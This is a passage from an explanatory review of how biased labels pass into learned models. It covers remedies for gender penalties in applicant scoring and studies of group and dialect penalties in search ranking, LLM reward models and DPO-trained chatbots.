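Both remedies removed most of the penalty's effect on the shortlist, although the labels had not changed. They also helped the employer. Of the 500 best applicants by merit, the BERT model trained on penalised scores found 356, and masking raised this to 377, compared with 391 for the control. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from masking words such as "engineering", which hint at gender but also reveal the applicant's sector. Sector counts towards merit in these data.

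The adversarially trained model found 415 of the best 500 people, 24 more than the control. The extra 24 were all men, since both models found 199 of the 250 best women. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing the information about gender made the network rely more on the other features. This can't be the whole explanation, because the control had no reason to use gender. The study gives only one result for each model, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

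The adversarial models still held some information about gender. Peña and colleagues plotted the first layer's values in two dimensions, with applicants close together if the network represented them similarly. Applicants clustered by job sector with merit-only scores, but with penalised scores these clusters disappeared and most applicants fell into two regions, one for each gender. Adversarial training brought the sector clusters back, but men and women still formed separate groups inside each one. This fits the shortlist, where men kept a small advantage.

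### Nine embeddings, with and without gendered words

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared removing gendered words with adversarial training across nine embeddings, from older word vectors such as GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They used the FairCVdb biographies, both in their original form and without explicit markers of gender. For each embedding, they first trained a classifier to guess an applicant's gender from the biography and competencies. The classifiers were right for 96.9 to 99.5 per cent of applicants with the original biographies, and still right for 74.5 to 80.2 per cent after the markers were removed.

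They then trained scoring models on penalised scores, with and without an adversary. The table gives averages over the nine embeddings, calculated from their published results for the top 100.

| Biographies and training | KL divergence | Selection ratio | Recall of the best men | Recall of the best women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 0.227 | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Original, with adversary | 0.092 | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
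| Markers removed, no adversary | 0.022 | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Markers removed, with adversary | 0.024 | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

Removing gendered words improved fairness more than adversarial training on the original text did. Adding an adversary after removing the words improved recall for nearly every embedding but did not consistently change the balance between men and women. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement removing gendered words but can't replace it.

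The penalty can drop a lot even when a classifier still guesses gender correctly three times in four, because that accuracy leaves a lot of doubt about each person and the deduction depends on the probability. Suppose the evidence of gender in men's and women's files follows two bell curves with the same spread. A model trained with squared error would then pass on more than nine-tenths of the average gap at the accuracies for the original biographies, but only about 30 to 45 per cent at the accuracies for the edited ones. The scoring models here minimised absolute error, so this is a rough guide, but it agrees with the direction and approximate size of the change.

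The pattern is much less clear among the nine edited versions. The text-embedding-3-large embedding revealed the most about gender and had the highest KL divergence of the nine, but it had the second-best selection ratio, 0.852. Chance could easily hide the relationship, because the shortlist has 100 people and the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points.

How the researchers chose their models also affects the comparison. They tuned settings such as the learning rate and layer size partly for fairness, even in the models without an adversary. The first row of the table therefore doesn't describe untreated models, which would probably have penalised women more. The researchers picked the settings with the smallest KL divergence between men and women, considering only those whose error against the penalised scores stayed within a set margin. That margin was 30 per cent for the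 original biographies and only 10 per cent for the edited ones. The models with original biographies were allowed more error in exchange for fairness and still did worse, which strengthens the case for removing the markers.

The results of adversarial training also seem to depend on how researchers set it up. With BERT and the original biographies, Peña and colleagues reduced the KL divergence to 0.042, while Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys reduced it only to 0.131. Shortlist length can't explain the difference, because it doesn't affect KL divergence.

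### Orthogonalisation, redaction and marginalisation

On real applications, a remedy must also work when men's and women's qualifications differ, a case FairCVdb excludes by design. Isley and colleagues tested three existing remedies on their admissions data and found a different weakness in each.

*Orthogonalisation* adjusts an embedding so that none of its numbers correlates with gender. The ideal version makes the whole embedding independent of gender, which is also the goal of adversarial training. Any decision based on such an embedding is also independent of gender, so women's share of the places must equal their share of the applicants. This is harmless if the groups are equally qualified, but in the earlier pool of 4,800 applicants, women were better qualified by half a standard deviation. A fully orthogonalised model would give them 500 of the 1,000 places, when by merit they would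 take 668. In the admissions experiment, orthogonalised models chose applicants with lower original scores than the best alternative did, and still showed a moderate gap in the paired test. Isley and colleagues add that the method may itself count as unlawful gender balancing in the United States.

*Redaction* removes signs of gender from the documents before the embedding model processes them, much as the biographies in FairCVdb were edited. This brings the paired gap to zero, but the redacted applications still contained clues to gender, and the scoring models continued to reproduce some of the penalty.

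*Marginalisation* keeps the original model but scores each applicant twice, once with a male-presenting file and once with a female-presenting one, and then takes a weighted average:

final score = w · h(male version) + (1 − w) · h(female version)

Here h is the model and w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Both versions of a file get the same average, so the paired gap is again zero. But marginalisation removes every effect of the swapped words, including any that made the prediction more accurate. With the officers' unaltered scores, the embedding model had favoured female-presenting files by 0.64 points, probably because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the embedding did not capture. Removing that advantage took points from women who had earned them. The marginalised models admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than models that Isley and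 colleagues built from a list of relevant criteria.

### Predicting from a rubric

Isley and colleagues' own remedy is to give the scoring model only what experts consider relevant, whereas the methods above start with the whole application and try to remove gender from it. They worked with the program's admissions officers to define 396 *rubric items*, such as the grade in a microeconomics course, years of work in a given sector or the strength of a referee's endorsement. Transcripts supply 335 of the items, letters 39, essays 14 and résumés 8. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each document and filled in the items. The scoring model received those values and some structured data, such as test scores, instead of a text embedding.

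A classifier could barely predict gender from the rubric, with an AUC of 61.7 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent from the text embedding. The scoring models showed almost no gap in the paired test, even when the labels favoured men by five points. Of the remedies tested, they also produced the admitted class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores, at every level of injected penalty. The results were similar with random forests and with an injected racial penalty.

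Two further comparisons help to explain why the rubric worked. Models given both the rubric and the text embedding still learned the penalty, so good information about merit is not enough while the embedding's clues to group membership remain. The researchers also trained models on random selections of the rubric models' features, from 81 up to the full 811, which included structured data and markers for missing values. The paired gap stayed near zero at every size, but the quality of the admitted class rose with the number of features. Leaving out the embedding therefore protects against the penalty, while a detailed rubric keeps the predictions accurate.

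The experiment probably favors the rubric somewhat. The officers' scores served as the merit-only scores, and the rubric came from the guide that the same officers use for scoring. When a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgments, the researchers looked for relevant information that the rubric had missed. A rubric fitted so closely to the reference scores has an advantage over a general-purpose embedding. The repeat with first-year grades is a fairer comparison, and the rubric models did better there too, picking students with higher grades. But it covers only students who had been admitted and enrolled.

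A rubric also can't stop a penalty that works through the rubric's own items. In the experiment that rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, the rubric models learned to overvalue those majors and eventually chose worse applicants than models using text embeddings. The researchers had exempted the three majors from the usual shrinking of coefficients, which made the distortion easier to learn, so this result may be close to a worst case.

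Isley and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and people may disagree about what belongs in it. They tested the method at a single master's program and used only one language model to fill in the items. Excluding group membership also prevents legitimate uses of it, such as in medicine, where it can help predict a patient's risk.

### Accuracy against which labels?

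Hiding information from a model usually makes it less accurate when measured against the old labels, because reproducing the penalty brings its predictions closer to those labels. This loss of accuracy is the main objection to all these remedies.

Petkova (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, removed explicit signs of gender from the biographies, then translated them into French and back to erase differences in style. The labels were again the penalised scores, but Petkova measured the error against both sets of scores in FairCVtest.

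| | Original biographies | Edited and translated |
|---|---|---|
| Average error against penalised scores | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Average error against merit-only scores | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Women in the top 100 | 23% | 44% |

The treatment did not increase the model's error against the merit-only scores, but an employer with only the old scores would conclude that it had more than doubled the error.

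It may seem odd that the error against merit did not fall, given how much the shortlist improved. The reason is that hiding gender doesn't remove the penalty from the labels. It spreads the effect evenly. If the labels put men 0.10 above equally competent women, a model that copies them is off by 0.10 for half of the applicants, and a model that can't detect gender is off by about 0.05 for all of them. The average is the same, but only the first kind of error changes the ranking. Petkova's figures fit a gap of about 0.10, smaller than the 0.2 that Ortega and colleagues reported for the earlier data. (The study did not test the translation separately from the editing, so its contribution is unknown.)

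Squared error does register the improvement, and the algebra shows when hiding gender helps. Suppose that women with a given file are better than men with the same file by γ points on average, with γ negative if they are worse. The labels mark women down by δ, and p is the share of women among people with that file. Telling the model each person's gender then changes its mean squared error against true merit by

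p(1 − p) · (δ² − γ²)

If the penalty is larger than the real difference in merit between men and women, the model judges merit more accurately without knowing gender. For example, with equal numbers of men and women, a penalty of 0.10 and a real difference of 0.04, knowing gender would add 0.0021 to the mean squared error. If the real difference is larger than the penalty, hiding gender makes the model less accurate.

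*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a rule that applies to any feature. Leaving a feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all other features, it goes with higher labels but worse true outcomes, or with lower labels but better true outcomes. The proof of this version assumes that the prediction is linear in the feature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For gender, it holds when women are better than their files suggest by less than the penalty, but the formula above shows that hiding gender also helps when they are slightly worse than their files suggest.

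The main example is a tool that predicts whether an arrested person will offend again. It is trained on records of later arrests, because nobody can observe every offence. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again, at least if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. But the heavier policing makes another arrest more likely. Including the neighbourhood as an input therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

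They also tested the idea on synthetic health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted future costs from 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 features that describe current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

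The rule is hard to apply because it depends on how a feature relates to the true outcome, which the data don't include. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true outcomes for a small sample, or simulating them under a range of plausible assumptions. They also prove that if the labels differ from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, giving the model more information generally helps. The case for hiding a feature therefore depends on evidence of label bias, such as the results of an audit study.

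### Reweighting the training examples

A developer can instead leave the inputs alone and change how much each label counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels are fair by some chosen standard, such as equal rates of "yes" in every group. They also assume that the labeler was otherwise trying to be accurate, so the biased labels are as close to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, as their amount of bias allows.

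In the simplest case, with one penalised group, these assumptions imply that bias multiplies the odds of a "yes" for every member by the same factor, relative to everyone else. Suppose the group is women and the factor is one half. A woman's true chance of 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) then falls to 33 per cent (1 to 2), and a true chance of 80 per cent (4 to 1) falls to 67 per cent (2 to 1). Counting each woman's "yes" twice as heavily as her "no" restores both chances exactly.

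Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the method finds it by trial and error. It trains a model and checks the group's selection rate. If the rate is too low, it increases the weight on the group's positive labels and trains again. The method doesn't change the recorded labels. Jiang and Nachum see this as a legal advantage over methods that do, such as Sariola and colleagues' repair based on audit data, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

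To test reweighting on data with known answers, they relabelled as "2" a random 20 per cent of the training images in a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels recognised 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly, against 97.9 per cent for one trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised accuracy to 96.2 per cent, but it needed to be given the fact that a tenth of the digits should be twos. An employer would similarly need to know what share of each group deserves a "yes".

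The result is harder to interpret on ordinary fairness datasets. On census income data, for example, reweighting reduced the measure of unequal selection from 0.117 to 0.004, but the error rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. Jiang and Nachum had to measure that error against the recorded labels, which may be biased, so we can't tell from it whether the predictions became better or worse.

The assumption about odds also matters. Suppose discrimination instead turns a random third of the "yes" labels that women deserve into "no". Women whose chance of a "yes" should be 50 per cent then have a 33 per cent chance, and those who should have 80 per cent have 53. Doubling the weight of each "yes" restores the first group to 50 per cent but raises the second only to 70. The second group would need a weight of 3.5, so using the same doubled weight for all women leaves the strongest undervalued. This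 may be one reason why Favier, Calders and colleagues found that reweighting dealt with selection bias but not with label bias.

### Constraining the model's decisions

The last approach keeps the inputs and the labels but allows only models that satisfy a fairness condition. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that this can recover the best possible yes-or-no rule from badly biased labels. Its condition, *equal opportunity*, requires the model to accept the same share of each group among people labelled "yes".

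A small example shows how the proof works. There are 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each deserve a "yes". No rule based on their files can be perfect. The best one accepts 100 people from each group, 80 of whom deserve a "yes", and rejects the other 20 who deserve one. Suppose that discrimination changes 40 per cent of the women's "yes" labels to "no" at random. Then 48 of the 100 women the best rule accepts still have a "yes" label, as do 12 of the 100 women it rejects.

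Measured against these labels, the best rule makes 64 mistakes about women. Rejecting every woman makes only 60, so ordinary training would lead to that instead. Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that accepts none of the women labelled "yes" must also accept none of the men labelled "yes", and rejecting all the men raises the mistakes about them from 40 to 100. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity. It accepts 48 of the 60 women labelled "yes", which is 80 per cent, the same as for men, because random flips remove the same proportion of "yes" labels from the women it accepts as from the women it misses.

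Blum and Stangl also allow for members of the penalised group who are missing from the data. If nobody is missing, their conditions reduce to

p · ρ < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η))

where p is the penalised group's share of the population, ρ is the share of its positive labels that discrimination flips, and η is the best rule's own error rate. In the example η is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.375. With equal numbers of men and women, the method works as long as fewer than 75 per cent of the women's positive labels are flipped. Without the constraint, the limit is 37.5 per cent. If women make up less than 37.5 per cent of the population, the constraint works for any ρ below 1.

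The choice of condition matters because *equalised odds*, which also requires equal false-positive rates, would rule out the best rule here. That rule accepts 52 of the 140 women labelled "no", or 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the men labelled "no". It seems to favour women only because many of those 52 have the wrong label. The same distortion affected the false-positive gap in the age experiment.

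Blum and Stangl also reject a requirement of equal selection rates, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. When labels are flipped and nobody is missing, the best rule in the example selects half of each group, so it meets the requirement. Working through that case gives the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande later derived exact conditions for equal selection rates in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), and the first condition also reduces to this inequality.

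The theorem needs strong assumptions. The groups must deserve a "yes" equally often, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, and there must be enough data to ignore chance. Sharma and Deshpande show that the theorem still holds if the best rule makes errors more often on some kinds of file than on others, within limits. They also extend it to other settings where the best rule is fair and clearly better than the alternatives.

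The assumption most likely to fail in hiring is that the flips are random. Suppose the 40 women who lose their "yes" have the weakest-looking files, as would happen if recruiters deducted a fixed number of points and then applied a cut-off. These 40 include the 20 whom the best rule misses anyway, so the rule accepts all 60 women still labelled "yes". Its acceptance rate among people with that label is then 100 per cent for women and 80 per cent for men. The constraint now rules out the best rule, and a developer who enforces the constraint would have to reject some deserving women or accept more men.

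The result is also limited to yes-or-no decisions, while most employers want a ranking. In the age experiment, employers called back only 19 per cent of even the young applicants, and the files barely predicted which ones. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for such data rejects nearly everyone, whatever their age. That rule satisfies equal opportunity but doesn't help the employer choose whom to interview.

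## When the labels are choices between items: search ranking and language-model reward models

Many ranking models learn from choices between items instead of scores. A search engine learns from the results people click, and chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. Each label records only that somebody picked one item over another, so a rater can't deduct points. A group is penalized when people pick its items less often than they should.

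### A penalty in pairwise choices

The standard model of such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. It gives each item i a quality rᵢ and assumes that a rater prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

An item's chance of winning depends only on the difference in quality between the two items. Two equal items each win half the time, and an item that is one unit better wins 73 per cent of the time. The units are log-odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

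Suppose raters act as though every item from one group were worth δ less than it is. With aᵢ equal to 1 for that group's items and 0 for the rest,

P(i beats j) = σ((rᵢ − δ·aᵢ) − (rⱼ − δ·aⱼ))

This is the original formula with rᵢ − δ·aᵢ in place of rᵢ. Training looks for scores s that minimise −log σ(s of the chosen item − s of the rejected item), averaged over all the choices. This is a form of cross-entropy, so it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each item really wins. If there are enough comparisons to link all the items, the best scores are therefore

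sᵢ = rᵢ − δ·aᵢ + constant

This is the same penalised score as before, except for the constant, which does not affect any comparison. The table shows the effect of a one-unit penalty.

| Quality of the group's item, compared with its rival | Should win | Wins against an item from outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit lower | 27% | 12% |
| Equal | 50% | 27% |
| 1 unit higher | 73% | 50% |
| 2 units higher | 88% | 73% |

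When both items belong to the group, the two deductions cancel and the better item wins as often as it would without the penalty. A test that uses only choices within a group therefore can't detect the penalty.

A model needs clues to an item's group to learn the penalty only if it must score new items. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes this task, learning to rank, from constructing a ranking of a fixed set of items. With a fixed set, each item can have its own fitted score, which includes the full penalty even if nothing about the item reveals its group. A model that scores new items must rely on their contents, so it deducts roughly δ·q(x), as with numerical labels. The product is approximate here because σ is nonlinear. If two equally good items have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to the group and δ is 1, the first wins 31.5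 per cent of the time. This corresponds to a score gap of 0.78, close to the 0.80 that the product gives.

### Clicks on search results

A person who searches chooses from a whole page of results. Models of clicks usually assume that people click a result if they look at it and find it attractive. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, placed the penalty in the second of these steps:

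P(attractive) = β·P(relevant)

Here β is 1 for most items and lower for the affected group. At β = 0.8, the group's items lose a fifth of the clicks they would get at β = 1. This is the same as the flipped-label penalty in the audit studies, with β = 1 − ρ.

The damage grows quickly as β falls. Suppose relevance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and items above 0.5 count as relevant. The attractiveness of the affected group's relevant items then runs from 0.5β to β, and a share 2 − 1/β of them still exceeds 0.5. That share is 75 per cent when β is 0.8 and 33 per cent when β is 0.6.

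The researchers then simulated the bias on real data, so this is another injection experiment. They used the 2009 entrance exam scores of Indian engineering applicants (grouped by gender), two sets of academic papers (grouped by how much other researchers cite their authors), and film ratings (grouped by country or box-office takings). They also used two standard collections for training search engines, Yahoo! and MSLR, with artificial groups based on features of the documents.

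The table gives results for β = 0.6, with items ordered directly by their biased or corrected scores. *NDCG* measures the quality of a ranking's first ten places, giving more credit for relevant items near the top, and is 1 for the best possible order. A common fairness rule gives each group exposure in proportion to its merit. The exposure ratio compares the affected group's relative exposure under this rule with the relative exposure it would get based on true relevance, and should also be 1.

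| Data | Estimated β | NDCG, biased | NDCG, corrected | Exposure ratio, biased | Exposure ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam | 0.547 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.600 | 0.901 |
| Academic papers (2020) | 0.614 | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.627 | 0.941 |
| Films, by country | 0.612 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0.958 |
| Yahoo! (one feature) | 0.626 | 0.885 | 0.988 | 0.641 | 0.941 |
| MSLR (one feature) | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.966 | 0.627 | 0.926 |

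The bias barely affected the quality of the film rankings, but the fairness rule failed in every case. A website could follow the rule exactly and still give the affected group about 40 per cent less exposure, relative to the other group, than its items deserve. A neural network trained on the biased scores also picked up the bias. On the Yahoo! data, its NDCG for new searches fell from 0.649 to 0.580, and the correction raised it to 0.645.

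The correction divides the affected group's scores by an estimate of β. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate β by assuming that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups and choosing the value that makes the corrected distributions most alike. Estimating β separately for each search would force the groups to be equal in every search, so they pool many searches. When the pools were too small, the method overcorrected, and the rankings were worse than with no correction.

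The method can also count a real difference between groups as bias. On the exam data it estimated 0.547 instead of 0.6 and, in a milder test, 0.727 instead of 0.8. Both estimates are about 9 per cent too low, which would be expected if the affected group's original scores were about 9 per cent lower than the other group's. The correction failed for one Yahoo! feature, where the affected group's items were on average only 0.3 times as relevant as the others.

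Later work has tried to use information about who made each choice. In *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024) gave each evaluator a separate bias parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. In their experiments, this method recovered the evaluators' biases very well and produced rankings closer to the unbiased ranking than competing methods did.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that knowing which rater made each choice isn't enough to determine how much of the raters' shared tendency is prejudice. Suppose one rater's choices fit a deduction of 1.0 from the group's items and another's fit a deduction of 0.4. The same choices fit equally well if the items really are 0.7 worse, the harsher rater deducts another 0.3 and the other adds 0.3. The choices determine the difference of 0.6 between the raters, but separating prejudice from a real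 difference in quality requires something beyond the choices, such as an assumption that the groups are equally good or a few judgments from raters known to be fair.

### How a reward model passes on a penalty

A *reward model* is a network, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, with the Bradley–Terry loss above. They then use its scores to train a chatbot, which learns to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best chatbot gives an answer y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

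π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and κ sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its starting point.

This step can enlarge a penalty. Suppose raters deduct one unit from answers that carry a sign of a group, so that they prefer an otherwise identical answer without the sign 73 per cent of the time. If κ is 0.5 and the original model produced both versions equally often, the fully trained chatbot will produce the version without the sign 88 per cent of the time. Whenever κ is below 1, the chatbot will favour that version more strongly than the raters did.

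Ferrara and colleagues tested this by planting a bias. They signed each answer in pairs of chatbot answers with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. The researchers gave them an average preference of about one unit for women's names and for Black-sounding names, which penalised men's names and white-sounding names. They then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

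| Model and training | Signs with a woman's name | Signs with a Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters, before DPO | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| After ordinary DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| After DPO with a bias parameter | 54.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before DPO | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| After ordinary DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| After DPO with a bias parameter | 49.2% | 55.5% |

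A third of the annotators leaned against the Black-sounding names, so annotators chose those names in only about 67 per cent of the pairs that differed only in the name. But the trained models used the Black-sounding names almost every time. The experiment is strong evidence that a language model can learn a preference shared among raters and show it more strongly than they do, although the annotators were simulated and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

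The remedy in the table adds a number for the raters' preference to each predicted choice during training, then drops it afterwards. The number accounts for the preference's effect on the votes, so the model can fit them without changing how it signs its answers. This removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift, with no loss in quality as judged by a separate reward model. Another method gave more weight to groups of annotators whose choices the model fitted badly. It removed only 4 to 18 per cent, because a bias that most annotators share produces little disagreement.

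The developer has to name the attribute in advance, and the method keeps that attribute as common in the model's outputs as it was before training. This worked here because the original models signed with each kind of name about equally often. If a model already favoured a group, the method would preserve that bias unless the developer set a different target.

### *Rejected Dialects*

Ferrara and colleagues planted the bias they studied partly because they knew of no public preference data that combined identified annotators with answers marked by gender or race. Evidence about real penalties therefore comes mostly from testing finished reward models. The most detailed study of dialect is *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). It compares African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, with what it calls White Mainstream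 English.

Most of their texts came from RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Removing examples with computer code left 1,843 prompts. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL with ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten rules that respell words to match their pronunciation. They also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream versions. They tested 17 reward models of roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters, including five language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

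All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Given a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but ranked them the other way when it was in AAL.

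This drop is not evidence of a fixed penalty on the dialect, because both answers in each pair were in AAL and equal deductions would leave the choice between them unchanged. A more likely explanation is that the models judge AAL less well because they have seen little of it. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public data used to train the reward models and found an average AAL score between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the AAL texts written by people.

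A penalty should appear when the same text is scored in both dialects. On the machine translations, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On the human-written texts, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no clear difference. Across the 17 models, the average gap was 0.68 standard deviations on the translations and about −0.07, slightly in favour of AAL, on the human-written texts.

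In the last test, which used conversations, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer above its AAL translation even when the prompt was in AAL. The gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a chatbot with these rewards would push it to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in, though the researchers measured only the scores and did not train a chatbot. Some speakers may prefer such replies. The researchers cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than a mainstream one.

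### Annotators, pre-training or faulty translation?

The contrast between the two sets of texts suggests that the reward models may have been marking down bad translations, rather than copying annotators who had marked down AAL. The translated answers include misspellings such as "date of buth", "lans of credit" and "uploat", and a model that penalizes misspelled words would produce much of the same gap. AAL-speaking students had rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. On the dialect classifier, translation raised the AAL score of the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, far below the 0.39 of real AAL.

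The human texts are inconclusive because most are tweets and none has a prompt, so they bear little resemblance to the answers that reward models normally score. Adding meaningless misspellings to the mainstream answers would show how much of the gap comes from spelling alone.

The training data also make biased annotators a weaker explanation. Two of the models learned their preferences from UltraFeedback, where an AI model rated the answers instead of people, yet they still favoured the mainstream translations by 0.48 and 0.93 standard deviations. Raters can also teach a penalty on a dialect only through pairs whose answers differ in dialect, and such pairs must be rare if AAL is rare in the data. Raters could still have taught a general preference for standard spelling, which would lower the scores of AAL answers.

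For other signs of group membership, there is better evidence that the preference data matter. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical answers. They trained seven language models as reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes to show which comment readers preferred. One model, trained on legal advice, chose the answer with the woman's sentence over the one with the man's about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 61 per cent when the woman's sentence was added to only the worse answer.

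Before this training, the language models differed in which sentences they preferred. Afterwards they all tended to favour "woman" over "man" and "Black" over the other racial groups. Models trained on a different dataset, with machine-written answers, usually favoured "white" over "Black". The direction of these preferences depended more on the dataset than on the original model, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from the data.

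That doesn't mean the Reddit voters favoured women. The same models scored an answer lowest when it had no identity sentence, so they may have learned that readers reward personal experience and applied this unevenly to unfamiliar sentences. Adding random identity sentences to both answers in the training pairs, while leaving the choices unchanged, made the models' accuracy depend much less on these sentences.

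Reward models also inherit preferences from the pre-trained language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. When ranking one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The original language models already differed in the same way. More preference data narrowed the difference, and it took about 100,000 pairs to offset most of it, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whichever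 preference data they were trained on.

These results are compatible if preference training mostly changes a model's judgments on subjects the choices provide evidence about. Reddit votes may provide a lot of evidence about personal statements, while ordinary preference data provide little about whether love is greater than freedom, so training leaves the original model's answer to that question in place. But the Llama and Gemma experiment concerned values, not penalties on groups, so it can't show how much pre-training contributes to a penalty on a dialect.

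In a broader benchmark, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score abstracts of research papers from eight academic fields. Every model's average scores differed significantly between fields. The study treats the fields as social groups and assumes that the abstracts are equally good. It reveals little about the cause of the gaps, because each field's texts were different and the gaps could come from subject matter or style. A paired test would hold both constant.

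Current evidence supports the claim that biased choices can give a language model a strong group preference, and that real preference data sometimes do so. It does not support blaming annotators for the gap in *Rejected Dialects*. Researchers could test that explanation by having AAL speakers write answers in both dialects and building training pairs that mix the two. They would then train the same base model twice, once on choices by annotators who saw the answers as written and once on choices by annotators who saw every answer in its mainstream version. Any extra penalty on AAL in the first model would come from the annotators' reaction to the dialect. A penalty in both models would have to come from elsewhere, most likely pre-training.
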